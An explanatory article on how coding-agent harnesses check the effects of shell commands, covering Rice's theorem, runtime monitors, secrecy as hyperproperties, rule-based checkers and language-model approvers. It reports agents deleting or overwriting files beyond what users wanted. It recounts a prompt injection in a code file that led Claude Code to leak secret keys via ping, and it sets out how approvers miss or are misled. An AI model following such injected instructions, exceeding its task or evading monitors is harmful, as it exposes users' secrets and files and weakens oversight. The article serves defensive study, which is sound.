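# Specifying the effects of code and shell commands run by language-model agents

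## How agents run code, and why the command text does not settle its effects

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by acting on a computer and reading the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex act mostly by editing files and running shell commands, which are lines of text that a program called the shell (Bash is the best known) interprets and executes. The agent usually has the same permissions on the machine as the person who started it, so a command can compile a project, wipe a disk or send a password to a stranger, and its text alone is often not enough to tell which it will do. Specifying a command's effects means stating what it may do, what it must never do and what it should achieve, precisely enough for a machine to check. Researchers disagree about where to state this and how to check it.

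### The loop

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's two parts, the model and the harness. The model takes a context and returns a completion, but never acts. The harness is the non-learned program around the model. It decides whether to run each action the model proposes, and runs those it allows. The word "agent" does not always cover both parts. Bolin (2026), for instance, uses it for the harness itself in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

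The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, but only the command is required. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that might name the shell tool and contain the command `cat README.md`. Nothing has happened on the machine yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

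The harness now runs the command, refuses it or prompts the user for approval. To run it, the harness passes the text to a shell. The shell splits the text into words, replaces some of them (a bare `~` becomes the path of the user's home directory) and starts the program named by the first word. To open or remove a file or make a network connection, that program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The machine changes only when the kernel carries out a system call. The harness then adds the program's printed output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating the process until a reply contains no tool call.

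The loop can be short: *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, notes that a session can repeat the loop hundreds of times. Each time, the harness must decide how to handle the command based on its text, before the effects occur somewhere else.

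### Effects and specifications

Here, an effect is anything that a run changes on the machine or sends out of it. A program that adds up numbers in memory and exits has no effect in this sense, however long it takes. Reading counts as an effect wherever the information can leave the machine, and in an agent it very often can, because the output of each command goes into the next query to the model. For example, `cat .env` prints a file where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. The command changes nothing on the disk, but if the model runs on a provider's servers, the next query sends the keys off the machine, and no later command can undo that.

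A specification states precisely which effects a run must, may and must not have. For a user who wants to clean up a project before recompiling it, a reasonable specification would be to remove the files the compiler produced and leave every other file unchanged. This specification mentions files but no commands, while the command is what the agent proposes to meet it.

### Two words, several outcomes

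The usual proposal for that job is `make clean`. Make is a program that builds software by following rules in a file called the Makefile; a rule has a name and a recipe, and the recipe consists of shell commands. By convention, the rule called `clean` deletes whatever compilation produced. GNU's *A Simple Makefile*, from the manual of the most common version of make, uses a text editor as its example, with eight object files (compiled pieces of the program) for `clean` to remove. A smaller project might have three:

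```
objects = main.o display.o files.o

clean:
	rm -f $(objects)
```

An agent that runs `make clean` in this project deletes up to three files, and the next compilation brings them back. Now suppose a second project, whose author, Ana, keeps the compiled files in a cache directory inside her home directory:

```
clean:
	rm -rf $(HOME)/$(cache)
```

With the options `-rf`, `rm` deletes a directory and everything in it without prompting for confirmation. A settings file used to set the variable `cache`, but someone removed that line. Make replaces an undefined variable with an empty string and by default prints no warning. The recipe therefore becomes `rm -rf /home/ana/`, and the same two-word command deletes everything in Ana's home directory.

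They can also do nothing. If either project contains a file named `clean`, make treats the rule as instructions for producing that file, finds the file already there and stops. For this reason, GNU's *Rules for Cleaning the Directory* advises authors to declare the rule "phony", meaning that its name refers to no file, but neither Makefile above does so. The name of a rule is only a label, and make runs the recipe under it without any information about the recipe's purpose.

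The text of `make clean` does not specify which Makefile applies, because Make looks in the current directory. In Codex, the tool call can include that directory as a separate argument. The tool described in Anthropic's *Bash tool* keeps one shell session open, with its variables and working directory, so a `cd` ten steps earlier can determine which Makefile `make clean` uses.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an approver can judge a command from its text alone. In its opening example, a user asks for a clean rebuild and the agent responds with `make clean && make`. In one workspace the `clean` rule deletes the `build/` directory, while in another it deletes the source code and `.git/`, which holds the project's recorded history. The experiment uses 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should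 leave alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request, command and file names, but with harmless code inside the tool. An approver that reads only the command receives identical input for both versions, so any decision that is right for one is wrong for the other. When a language model had to approve or block based on the command alone, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the model blocked the harmless command in 52.0% of the twins.

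Wu and colleagues deliberately put the harm where the command text could not show it, so these percentages measure a limit on what the text can reveal, not how often commands in ordinary work hide their effects this way. A harness could also read the Makefile, which would be enough for the two recipes above. But a recipe may call a script, which may call another script or a compiled program, and no method can work out in advance what every possible program will do.

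### Many commands, one outcome

The converse holds as well. In a directory with a single file called `notes.txt` and no subdirectories, each of these commands removes it:

```
rm notes.txt
unlink notes.txt
find . -name notes.txt -delete
python3 -c "import os; os.remove('notes.txt')"
```

Zhong and colleagues list these same four ways of deleting a file and add that there are countless others. A harness that blocks the word `rm` blocks only one of the four. On Linux, all four delete the file through the same system call, `unlink` or its near-identical variant `unlinkat`, which suggests that the operating system may be a better place to look for a command's effects than the command line.

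A command can also send data out of the machine when that isn't its usual purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a utility for testing whether another computer responds, rather than `curl`, which is made for transferring data and would make a reviewer suspicious. Claude Code let `ping` run without asking the user. Instructions that an attacker had hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and then ping a domain name that contained them. Looking up that name delivered the keys to the attacker's server.

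The effects of a command are a function of the command and its environment, which is the state of files, links, variables, installed programs, privileges and other processes when the command runs. The harness has the full command, but it has information about only the parts of the environment it checks.

### Narrow tools, and why there is a shell anyway

Most harnesses also offer tools that do one thing. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* can view a file, create one, insert text or replace one string with another. The harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) has a `write_file` tool that takes a path, the content and an overwrite flag. A call to such a tool almost fully specifies its effect, which is that the file at this path will hold this text. The people who wrote the harness also wrote the code that carries out the call, so the call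 doesn't run third-party code such as a Makefile, and the harness can check the path before it writes.

Some of the problem remains. A path can run through a symbolic link, which is a file system entry that redirects to another location, so Fan and colleagues' harness works out where each path leads and rejects any that ends up outside the project. Writing a file can also cause damage later. An agent that edits one line of a Makefile's `clean` rule makes exactly the change the call states, but the edit also changes what `make clean` will delete the next time it runs.

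Agents need more than tools like these because much of software work consists of running programs that no tool's author foresaw, such as the project's own tests, its compiler, or a package's installer. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) compares OpenAI's shell tool with an earlier one that executed only Python, and gives running Go or Java programs and starting a web server as examples of what the shell makes possible. A narrower wrapper would not help much, because a `run_tests` tool with a tidy schema would still execute whatever code the project's tests contain, and so would have the same problem as `make clean`.

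Agents with a shell also tend to do better. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares five kinds of interface on two benchmarks of office work. Bash alone outscored both interfaces without a shell and was among the cheapest, and adding specialised tools to it brought no detectable gain. Fan and colleagues found more mixed results when they removed a harness's file, search and web tools, leaving only Bash. They measured success on 500 bug reports from real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) and 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The largest of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models improved by 3.6 and 5.6 percentage points, and its cost per task fell by 53% and 30%, but only the gain on the bug reports was statistically significant. The smallest Nemotron-3 lost 15.0 and 10.1 points, in good part because it kept calling the removed tools. Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost 23.2 points on the bug reports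 and gained 6.7 on the command-line tasks. The case for a bare shell is therefore stronger for models that are better at using it, and builders of the most capable agents have the least reason to remove it.

### Two kinds of requirement

The specification for tidying up a project had two requirements. The run must not remove anything except compiled files, and it must remove the compiled files. The first rules out certain effects, while the second requires the effect the user asked for, and a checker can satisfy one while completely failing the other. For example, a harness that refuses every command will never delete a home directory, but it will never do what the user asked either. Zhong and colleagues saw this in practice when Google's Gemini CLI failed to execute the command on two of their eleven tasks with hidden destructive side effects, which avoided the damage but left the tasks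 undone.

Wu and colleagues therefore sort the outcomes of each task into harmful, safely completed and safely refused. They tested an agent on 682 development tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job causes damage. Without any approval step, the agent did harm in 19.7% of tasks and safely completed 57.4%. Adding the checker from *CARE* (2026), which examines a command's structure, the paths it targets and known dangerous idioms, reduced harm to 15.0% but also reduced safe completion to 47.9%, a loss of about two percentage points for every point of harm avoided. Each system ran each task only once, so small differences in these numbers are weak evidence.

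The two demands also differ in when a checker can apply them. A forbidden deletion is a violation as soon as it happens, and a monitor that detects the attempt can block it without knowing how the run would have ended. Whether the object files are gone depends on the end state, and the command's report of success is poor evidence of that. GNU suggests putting a hyphen before `rm` in the `clean` recipe so that make continues if `rm` fails. As a result, `make clean` can finish without an error and leave every object file in place.

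Prohibitions are easier to write in advance because a rule such as "never read the user's private keys" suits nearly every task, while the required outcome has to come from the request. The request also helps determine what should be forbidden, since deleting a directory may be the goal of one task and do serious damage in another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a security policy only as constraints on actions and information flows, and acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it captures what the user intended.

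Researchers have proposed five places to state and check the specification. The first is the command text, which *CARE* checks for warning signs before anything runs. The second is the script's meaning, which can be analysed using a formal model of what the shell and its usual programs do. The third is the agent's programming language, which could be changed so that a program can use only the files and connections explicitly given to it. The fourth is the operating-system boundary, where the kernel, or a sandbox it enforces, blocks forbidden system calls no matter which program makes them. The fifth is the set of changes the command actually makes, which can be checked before they become permanent by running the command on a copy of the files or holding its changes in a separate layer.

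## What can be decided about a program before it runs

A harness that reads the Makefile as well as the command can judge `make clean` correctly in both of the projects above. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 limits how much more it could work out by reading further. A checker can always answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the letters `rm`. Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning what happens when it runs. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

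Rice proved this for the results that programs compute, but the argument also works for actions such as deleting a file. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies it to the actions of programs that language models write. The proof for deleting one particular file, F, is short.

### The proof for deleting a file

The starting point is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If an algorithm D could, someone could write a program G that reads the text of a program, uses D to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. G loops forever if D's answer is yes and finishes if the answer is no. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops if D's answer is that G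 finishes, and finishes if D's answer is that G loops. D is wrong either way, so no such D exists.

Next, take any program p that only calculates and touches no files (the halting problem is just as unsolvable for these), with its input already written into it. Put it in a script, in a directory that contains F:

```
python3 p.py
rm -f F
```

The shell runs `rm` on the second line once p has ended, even if p ended with an error. If p runs forever, the shell never reaches `rm`. The script therefore deletes F exactly when p halts.

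Anyone with a perfect checker for "deletes F" could solve the halting problem. To find out whether p halts, they would give the checker these two lines, without running them, and read its answer. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no perfect checker exists. The same argument works if the second line instead mails a password to a stranger.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, has an example that shows the difficulty in a single program. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program tries the even numbers in turn and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. In Python, with deletion as the forbidden action, the core of it would be:

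```
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
os.remove("F")
```

A checker that could tell whether these lines ever delete F would settle the conjecture.

### What remains possible

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program in a general-purpose language. A checker may still be right about nearly all the scripts people write, and it can avoid mistakes altogether if it is allowed to answer "unknown". The theorem also doesn't make any particular script impossible to understand. For example, anyone can work out what `rm -f main.o` does in a given directory.

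Amer and colleagues consider a guard, a program that blocks or passes each output of a language model, and assume that the model can produce any text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, because someone could perfect a guard with finitely many mistakes by adding a list of them. A guard that blocks every forbidden output therefore also blocks infinitely many harmless ones, and a guard that passes every harmless output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. These mistakes can still be a tiny fraction of all outputs, and Amer and colleagues point out that their result puts no lower limit on the average error.

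Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the difficulty of checking comes more from adversaries than from typical programs. Coding agents don't write random programs, so this is only indirect evidence about everyday scripts. But adversaries do matter for agents, which run code from strangers. Anyone with a copy of a checker can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the verdict. The checker can avoid being wrong only by refusing the program or giving no verdict. These hard cases don't have to be long, because for any set of rules n bits long that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rules fail to approve.

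Confirming that a script deletes F is easier than confirming that it never does. A checker can confirm a deletion by simulating the script for long enough. If the script never deletes F, simulation alone may run forever without establishing that, as it would with the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true. A gatekeeper also doesn't need to classify every program. In Pérez-Acle's account, it can use a list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse any others.

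### Finite machines

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory, including those that record the program's current position, has only 2ⁿ possible states. After 2ⁿ steps, a program that receives no outside input has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. A checker could therefore decide whether the program stops by simulating that many steps. However, one kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so running that many steps is impractical.

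Harnesses also put time limits on commands. A checker can determine whether a script deletes F within ten minutes, if only by running the script on a copy of the machine for ten minutes. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must take essentially the whole limit on some program.

Checking a program before it runs takes more work when its input is unknown. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give "the program stops within 100 steps" as an example of a policy that a checker can decide in advance. The checker simulates the program on every input the program could read in 100 steps. If each input symbol has just two possible values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

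### Refusing and restricting

A harness can get around the theorem in three ways. It can refuse any program its checker cannot prove safe, restrict the language so that a proof is always possible, or run the program and intervene when it is about to break a rule.

Refusing means choosing which kind of mistake to make. An over-approximation of a script's effects includes every effect the script can have, and perhaps some that it can't. An under-approximation includes only effects the script can have, and perhaps not all of them. In the following script, `$1` is the first argument that the caller supplies:

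```
dir=src
if [ "$1" = clean ]; then dir=build; fi
echo "working in $dir"
if [ "$1" = clean ]; then rm -rf "$dir"; fi
```

Called with `clean`, it deletes `build`. Called any other way, it deletes nothing. The only directory it can delete, then, is `build`.

A simple over-approximating checker lists the values that each variable might hold, without recording which branch each value came from. After the second line, its list for `dir` contains `src` and `build`, so it reports that the last line can delete either. If the rule is to protect `src`, it rejects a harmless script. An under-approximating checker might follow only the run without an argument and report no deletions, so it would pass the script even under a rule protecting `build`, which the script can delete.

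Over-approximating and under-approximating checkers are each reliable in one direction. When an over-approximating checker finds no forbidden deletion, there is none. When an under-approximating checker finds one, it is real, and the checker can show the run that causes it. Under-approximation suits bug-finding, and SaSh, a research tool that analyses shell scripts, under-approximates on purpose. A harness needs over-approximation to guarantee against harm, but it will then also refuse some harmless work. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with the policy that a program must eventually stop. A checker can enforce the policy by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it then rejects every program that takes longer to stop.

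A program's author can reduce that work by supplying the proof. With proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a program arrives with a proof that it satisfies the policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking a given proof always finishes, even though searching for one may not. As Hamlen and colleagues observe, a checker can therefore decide some questions about a program and its proof together that it could not decide about the program alone. For a shell script, the proof would have to cover every program the script calls, which is much more code than the script itself.

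The proof of the theorem relies on two facts, that p can be any program and that the script can then delete F. Restricting the language removes one of them. In a language without unbounded loops or recursion, every program finishes, and a checker could in principle follow all its paths. In a language where a program can reach only the files it is given, a checker only needs to look at what the program received. TACIT, a system in which agents write code in a restricted language, builds on this idea. The recipe `rm -f main.o display.o files.o` also belongs to a restricted language if that language can only delete named files. The difficulty returns if a recipe can call any program.

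### What watching the run can enforce

Guaranteeing in advance that a program will never perform a forbidden action is as hard as the halting problem, but Hamlen and colleagues explain that a monitor can enforce the same rule by waiting until the program is about to perform the action and then blocking it. With the two-line script above, the monitor lets p run and blocks `rm` if the shell reaches it, so it never has to determine whether p halts. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact, never wrongly allowing or blocking an action, for any policy that consists of a list of harmful actions, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one. They take this as a reason to control an agent's actions at the system boundary instead of judging in advance the text that requests them.

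*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies can be enforced by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitors it considers observe the program's steps one at a time and end the program if its next step would break the policy. Because they have no information about what the program will do later or would have done in another run, they can only enforce policies that meet three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. Later steps must not be able to repair a violation, because the program might stop before taking them. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term for requirements that some bad thing never happens.

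"Never delete F" is a safety property, but "delete the object files" isn't, because a run that hasn't yet deleted them may still do so. In the tidying-up example, a monitor can therefore enforce only the prohibition. In Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a paid seller from doing anything except deliver, but it can't ensure delivery, because the seller can stop acting. Deadlines only partly solve this. A rule that nobody may wait for a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it, because ending the program doesn't stop the clock. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is in program steps instead of seconds.

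Schneider writes policies as security automata, which change state as the program runs. The automaton for "send nothing after reading a file" has two states. In the first, the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, where the program may do anything except send. If the program tries to send in the second state, the monitor ends the program. Someone must still decide which real events count as sending, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it. The `ping` that carried secret keys out of Claude Code was one of these, and a definition of sending that covered only programs for transferring data would have missed it.

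Hamlen and colleagues later showed that a monitor still can't enforce some safety properties, because it also has to be able to intervene in time. Their example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor can detect the violation only at that last step, when two programs already hold the resource. Preventing it would require determining, at the time of the signal, whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which is another form of the halting problem. Even a timely intervention can leave a program half finished and someone with work to undo, while a checker that rejects the program before it runs leaves nothing to clean up.

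### Why secrecy takes more than one run

Here are two one-line Bash scripts that read a four-digit PIN from a file:

```
pin=$(cat pin.txt); echo "${pin:0:1}"
pin=$(cat pin.txt); echo 7
```

One script reads a PIN from a file and prints its first digit, while another reads the same file but always prints 7. If the PIN is 7315, both print 7, so a monitor that records reads and outputs has the same record for each, although only the first script leaks anything. If the PIN is 2315, the first script prints 2 instead. Saying that a script doesn't leak the PIN means that its output would have been the same with another PIN, which is a comparison between runs.

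*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example showing that testing runs one at a time cannot replace comparing them. A system holds a secret bit h, and on each run it may output 0, 1 or h. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. Removing every run except those that output h leaves a system that always reveals the secret, which violates the policy. If the policy could be checked one run at a time, removing runs could never turn a system that satisfies it into one that violates it.

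Researchers distinguish two kinds of policy. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of its runs is one of them. For example, secrecy can be stated as the hyperproperty that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider must go on looking the same, so a violation is a pair of runs. The standard logics for describing how runs unfold over time can refer to only one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) therefore introduced logics for expressing hyperproperties.

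A checker can search for a violating pair by joining a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. It starts both with the same public values, lets the secrets differ, and tests whether the public values agree at the end. This turns the comparison into a question about single runs of the doubled program, though Rice's theorem still applies. A monitor could run two copies side by side and compare them live, but they may produce the same output at different speeds. If one has printed something and the other hasn't, the monitor might have to wait forever to determine whether the second is slow or has stopped for good. Pérez-Acle proves that, for this reason, no procedure can reliably confirm every leak, or every absence of one.

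A monitor of one run therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check. Schneider notes that all monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a policy that rules out leaks but also forbids some runs that leak nothing. "No network use after reading the key" is one such rule. It prevents leaks because whatever a program sends before reading the key cannot depend on the key's contents, and the program sends nothing afterwards. But it also stops a script that reads the key to check its format and then downloads a library.

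The rule is even more restrictive for a whole agent than for one script. If the model runs on a provider's servers, each query to it uses the network, so an agent that had read the key could not take another step. The rule must also stay in force after a command finishes, because one script can copy the key into `notes.txt` and another can send `notes.txt` an hour later without opening the key file.

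*Tether* (2026) describes an agent policy engine that takes earlier actions into account when deciding on the next one. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules, seven of them for protecting secrets, and a policy of that size can easily contain mistakes. Users can therefore write down what the policy should guarantee, for instance that secret data never reaches the agent's context. A language model then searches for a proof that the guarantee holds for action sequences of any length, and the proof assistant Lean checks each step of the proof. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof concerns one fixed set of rules rather than arbitrary programs. The guarantee still depends on the rules classifying secrets and actions correctly.

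Hamlen and colleagues describe another approach, which is to change the program before it runs. In their example, untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if a certain secret file were not in its directory. No monitor can enforce this, because checking it again requires comparing two runs. But a harness can rewrite each program so that any directory listing it requests leaves out the file. Programs that would have ignored the file then behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it no longer can. The harness doesn't need to determine which kind each program is.

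## The case for checking the command text

Many of the commands an agent runs have effects that are easy to tell from the command text. For example, `grep -rn "TODO" src/` searches the files under `src/` for a word and prints the lines that contain it, and a program can recognise such a command as easily as a person who knows the shell can. The program can pass the commands it doesn't recognise to a person or another tool, so it doesn't have to decide every case, which Rice's theorem rules out.

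Checking text is also fast. The rule-based part of the checker in *CARE* takes about a third of a millisecond per command, so a harness can check every command in a long session without a noticeable delay. The checker can refuse a command before it starts, which matters most for secrets, since nobody can take back a password that has left the machine. Users can also read and correct the rule that blocked a command, which is much harder to do with a language model's judgement.

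### From the command line to a verdict

Harnesses commonly use three kinds of rules, which allow a command, refuse it or ask the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks refusing rules first, then asking rules, then allowing rules, and applies the first that matches. A user can therefore allow all `git` commands and still forbid `git push`.

One line can hold several commands. If a user has allowed everything that begins with `make` and an agent proposes `make clean && git push`, a filter that compares the whole line with the rule lets the push through. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* explains that the coding agent avoids this by splitting the line at operators such as `&&` and checking each part. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, refuses the whole line if the rules refuse any part, asks if any part needs approval, and runs the line unprompted only if the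 rules allow every part.

Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules for shell commands in six harnesses:

| Harness | Default rules | Lines of code behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | not public |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 |
| Cursor | none | none |

The rule counts are a poor guide to how well each harness protects its user. Cursor has no default rules, but it runs shell commands in a sandbox unless the user agrees to run one outside it. OpenCode has ten rules and no sandbox.

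The rules that users add are often very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule that allows shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules covered every command that starts with an interpreter such as `python` or `node`. An agent can write any program in Python, so such a rule in effect switches the filter off.

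### A checker that weighs evidence

A filter that matches patterns treats every match alike. The checker in *CARE* adds up evidence instead, and it works in three stages.

The checker first rewrites the command into a standard form without running it. It strips wrappers such as `bash -c "..."`, resolves quotation marks and decodes simple encodings, so that later rules don't need a separate version for each way of writing the same command. It also keeps the original words.

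The second stage gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. The syntax score comes from a parser that looks for risky structures. Piping text into an interpreter scores 1.00, while an ordinary pipe scores 0.05. The class score comes from looking up the program in a list of about 250 names. Programs that only read, such as `ls`, score 0, network programs such as `rsync` score 0.40, and `mkfs`, which formats a disk, scores 1.00. The path score depends on which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading a system file in `/etc` scores 0.10 and writing one scores 0.70, but reading or writing a file of access keys scores 0.85. The pattern score comes from 139 rules describing known dangerous idioms, most of them based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

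Class, path and pattern each count for 30% of the total score, and syntax counts for 10%. The checker allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. For example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a compiled project to another machine. It scores 0 for syntax and path, 0.40 for class, and 0.75 for pattern because it matches a rule about transfers between machines. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal.

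The third stage handles these unclear cases. The checker refuses some of them if one piece of evidence is strong enough. For example, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` scores 0.255 from its path alone, which is in the unclear range, but the checker refuses any command in that range that accesses a file of secrets. A language model decides the remaining cases, given the command, its score, the rules it matched and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The model allowed the `rsync` command.

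The main test used 220 dangerous commands, mostly from public collections of attacks, and 329 harmless ones. The checker refused 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and three of the harmless ones (0.91%). Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands it caught with the share of its refusals that were correct, was 85.64%. A language model that judged every command without the checker had an F1 score of 73.09% and refused 11.25% of the harmless commands. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached the checker's own model, which allowed three harmless `rsync` commands that would otherwise have been refused and no dangerous commands.

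Most of this performance comes from the list of program names. Without the class score, F1 fell to 58.31%, a bigger drop than removing any other part caused. A program missing from the list gets 0.35 for its class, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so the checker allows the command unless something else in it looks suspicious. This may help explain why the checker prevented so little of the harm in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

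In tests with three other collections of dangerous commands, the checker refused 8% to 13% of the harmless commands, some of which contained alarming words such as `rm`. Its F1 was 68.91% on ways of turning ordinary programs into attack tools, 66.33% on published exploits, and 88.62% on deliberately disguised commands. A plain list of 22 patterns did better on the published exploits, with an F1 of 81.52%.

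In another experiment, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to prompts asking for attacks. Without the checker, 74.83% of them ran successfully in a sandbox. With the full checker, 52.50% did. When only the rules were used and every unclear case was refused, 37.33% did. The judge was the same model that had written the attacks, which may be why it accepted commands the rules had marked as doubtful. Running successfully is also only a rough measure of harm.

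### When harm is rare

Dangerous commands made up 40% of the main test. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful in real use, and a company's agents run a million commands. If the rates from the main test hold, the checker stops 76 of the 100 harmful commands and lets 24 through. It also refuses 0.91% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 9,100, so only one refusal in 121 is correct. If one command in 100 were harmful, an example that *CARE* uses, nearly half the refusals would be correct.

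If one command in 10,000 is harmful, at least half of the checker's refusals will be correct only if it refuses no more than about one in 13,000 harmless commands. A test with 329 harmless commands is far too small to detect a rate that low. Even the measured rate of 0.91% is uncertain because it comes from only three refusals, and the true rate on similar commands could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%.

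The harm done by 9,100 wrong refusals depends on who has to deal with them. An agent can often try something else. When an agent had five attempts at each of 300 everyday tasks, the checker refused four commands in all, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did without a checker. A person who receives 9,100 requests for approval, of which 76 matter, will probably stop reading them.

### Questions with exact answers

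For some questions, a checker can avoid wrong refusals altogether. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a verifier that tests whether a command is valid before it runs. The test set has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth are valid commands from a collection of human-written examples, and the rest are the same kind of command with one mistake added: broken syntax, a nonexistent program, or a long or short option that the program doesn't have.

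The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Two of its three checks made no wrong rejections and caught half of the errors by themselves. The syntax check has Bash parse the command without executing it. The program check looks for the program in the directories where the shell would look. Both test exactly the property in question, since a command has valid syntax if Bash can parse it and a program is available if the shell can find it.

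The third check compares the command's options with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. Extraction misses some options, and all 198 wrong rejections were valid commands that used one of them. Althoubi reduced the wrong rejections to 7.0% by ignoring options with a single dash and several letters, which are the hardest to interpret, and recommends that a harness warn about a doubtful option instead of blocking the command.

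The exactness has limits in practice. Bash's parser rejects an incomplete fragment that an agent means to finish later, and the program check misses aliases and functions defined in the current session. The mistakes in the test set were also artificial, so the 95.8% may not hold for the errors that models make. More importantly, the verifier checks only whether a command is valid, so it would accept a destructive command such as `rm -rf ~`.

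A parser cannot determine whether a command is harmful, so whoever writes the rules has to list dangerous programs and sensitive paths. These lists have gaps, as the lists of options do, but their gaps make a filter allow harmful commands rather than make the verifier reject valid ones.

### Language models as approvers

A fixed list also does not account for the user's request, which partly determines what should be forbidden. Developers have therefore started using language models to approve commands, and two companies have published error rates.

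Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files or editing the project. The classifier then quickly judges each remaining action, with an instruction to block when in doubt, and reviews the blocked actions again more slowly.

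The quick step alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, and both steps together blocked 0.4%. But the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the quick step alone. With only 52 cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions mean that the classifier stops about 83 harmful actions per million and blocks 4,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 49 is correct.

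In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In one example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project) as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

OpenAI uses a separate reviewing agent only when Codex wants to do something outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. In a sample of OpenAI's own Codex sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests, but this doesn't measure its accuracy, because some of the other 0.9% may have deserved refusal. In artificial tests, it stopped 90.3% of actions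 that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The rate for hidden-instruction attacks falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses minor. They say the reviewer provides no guarantees, and they found ways to mislead it.

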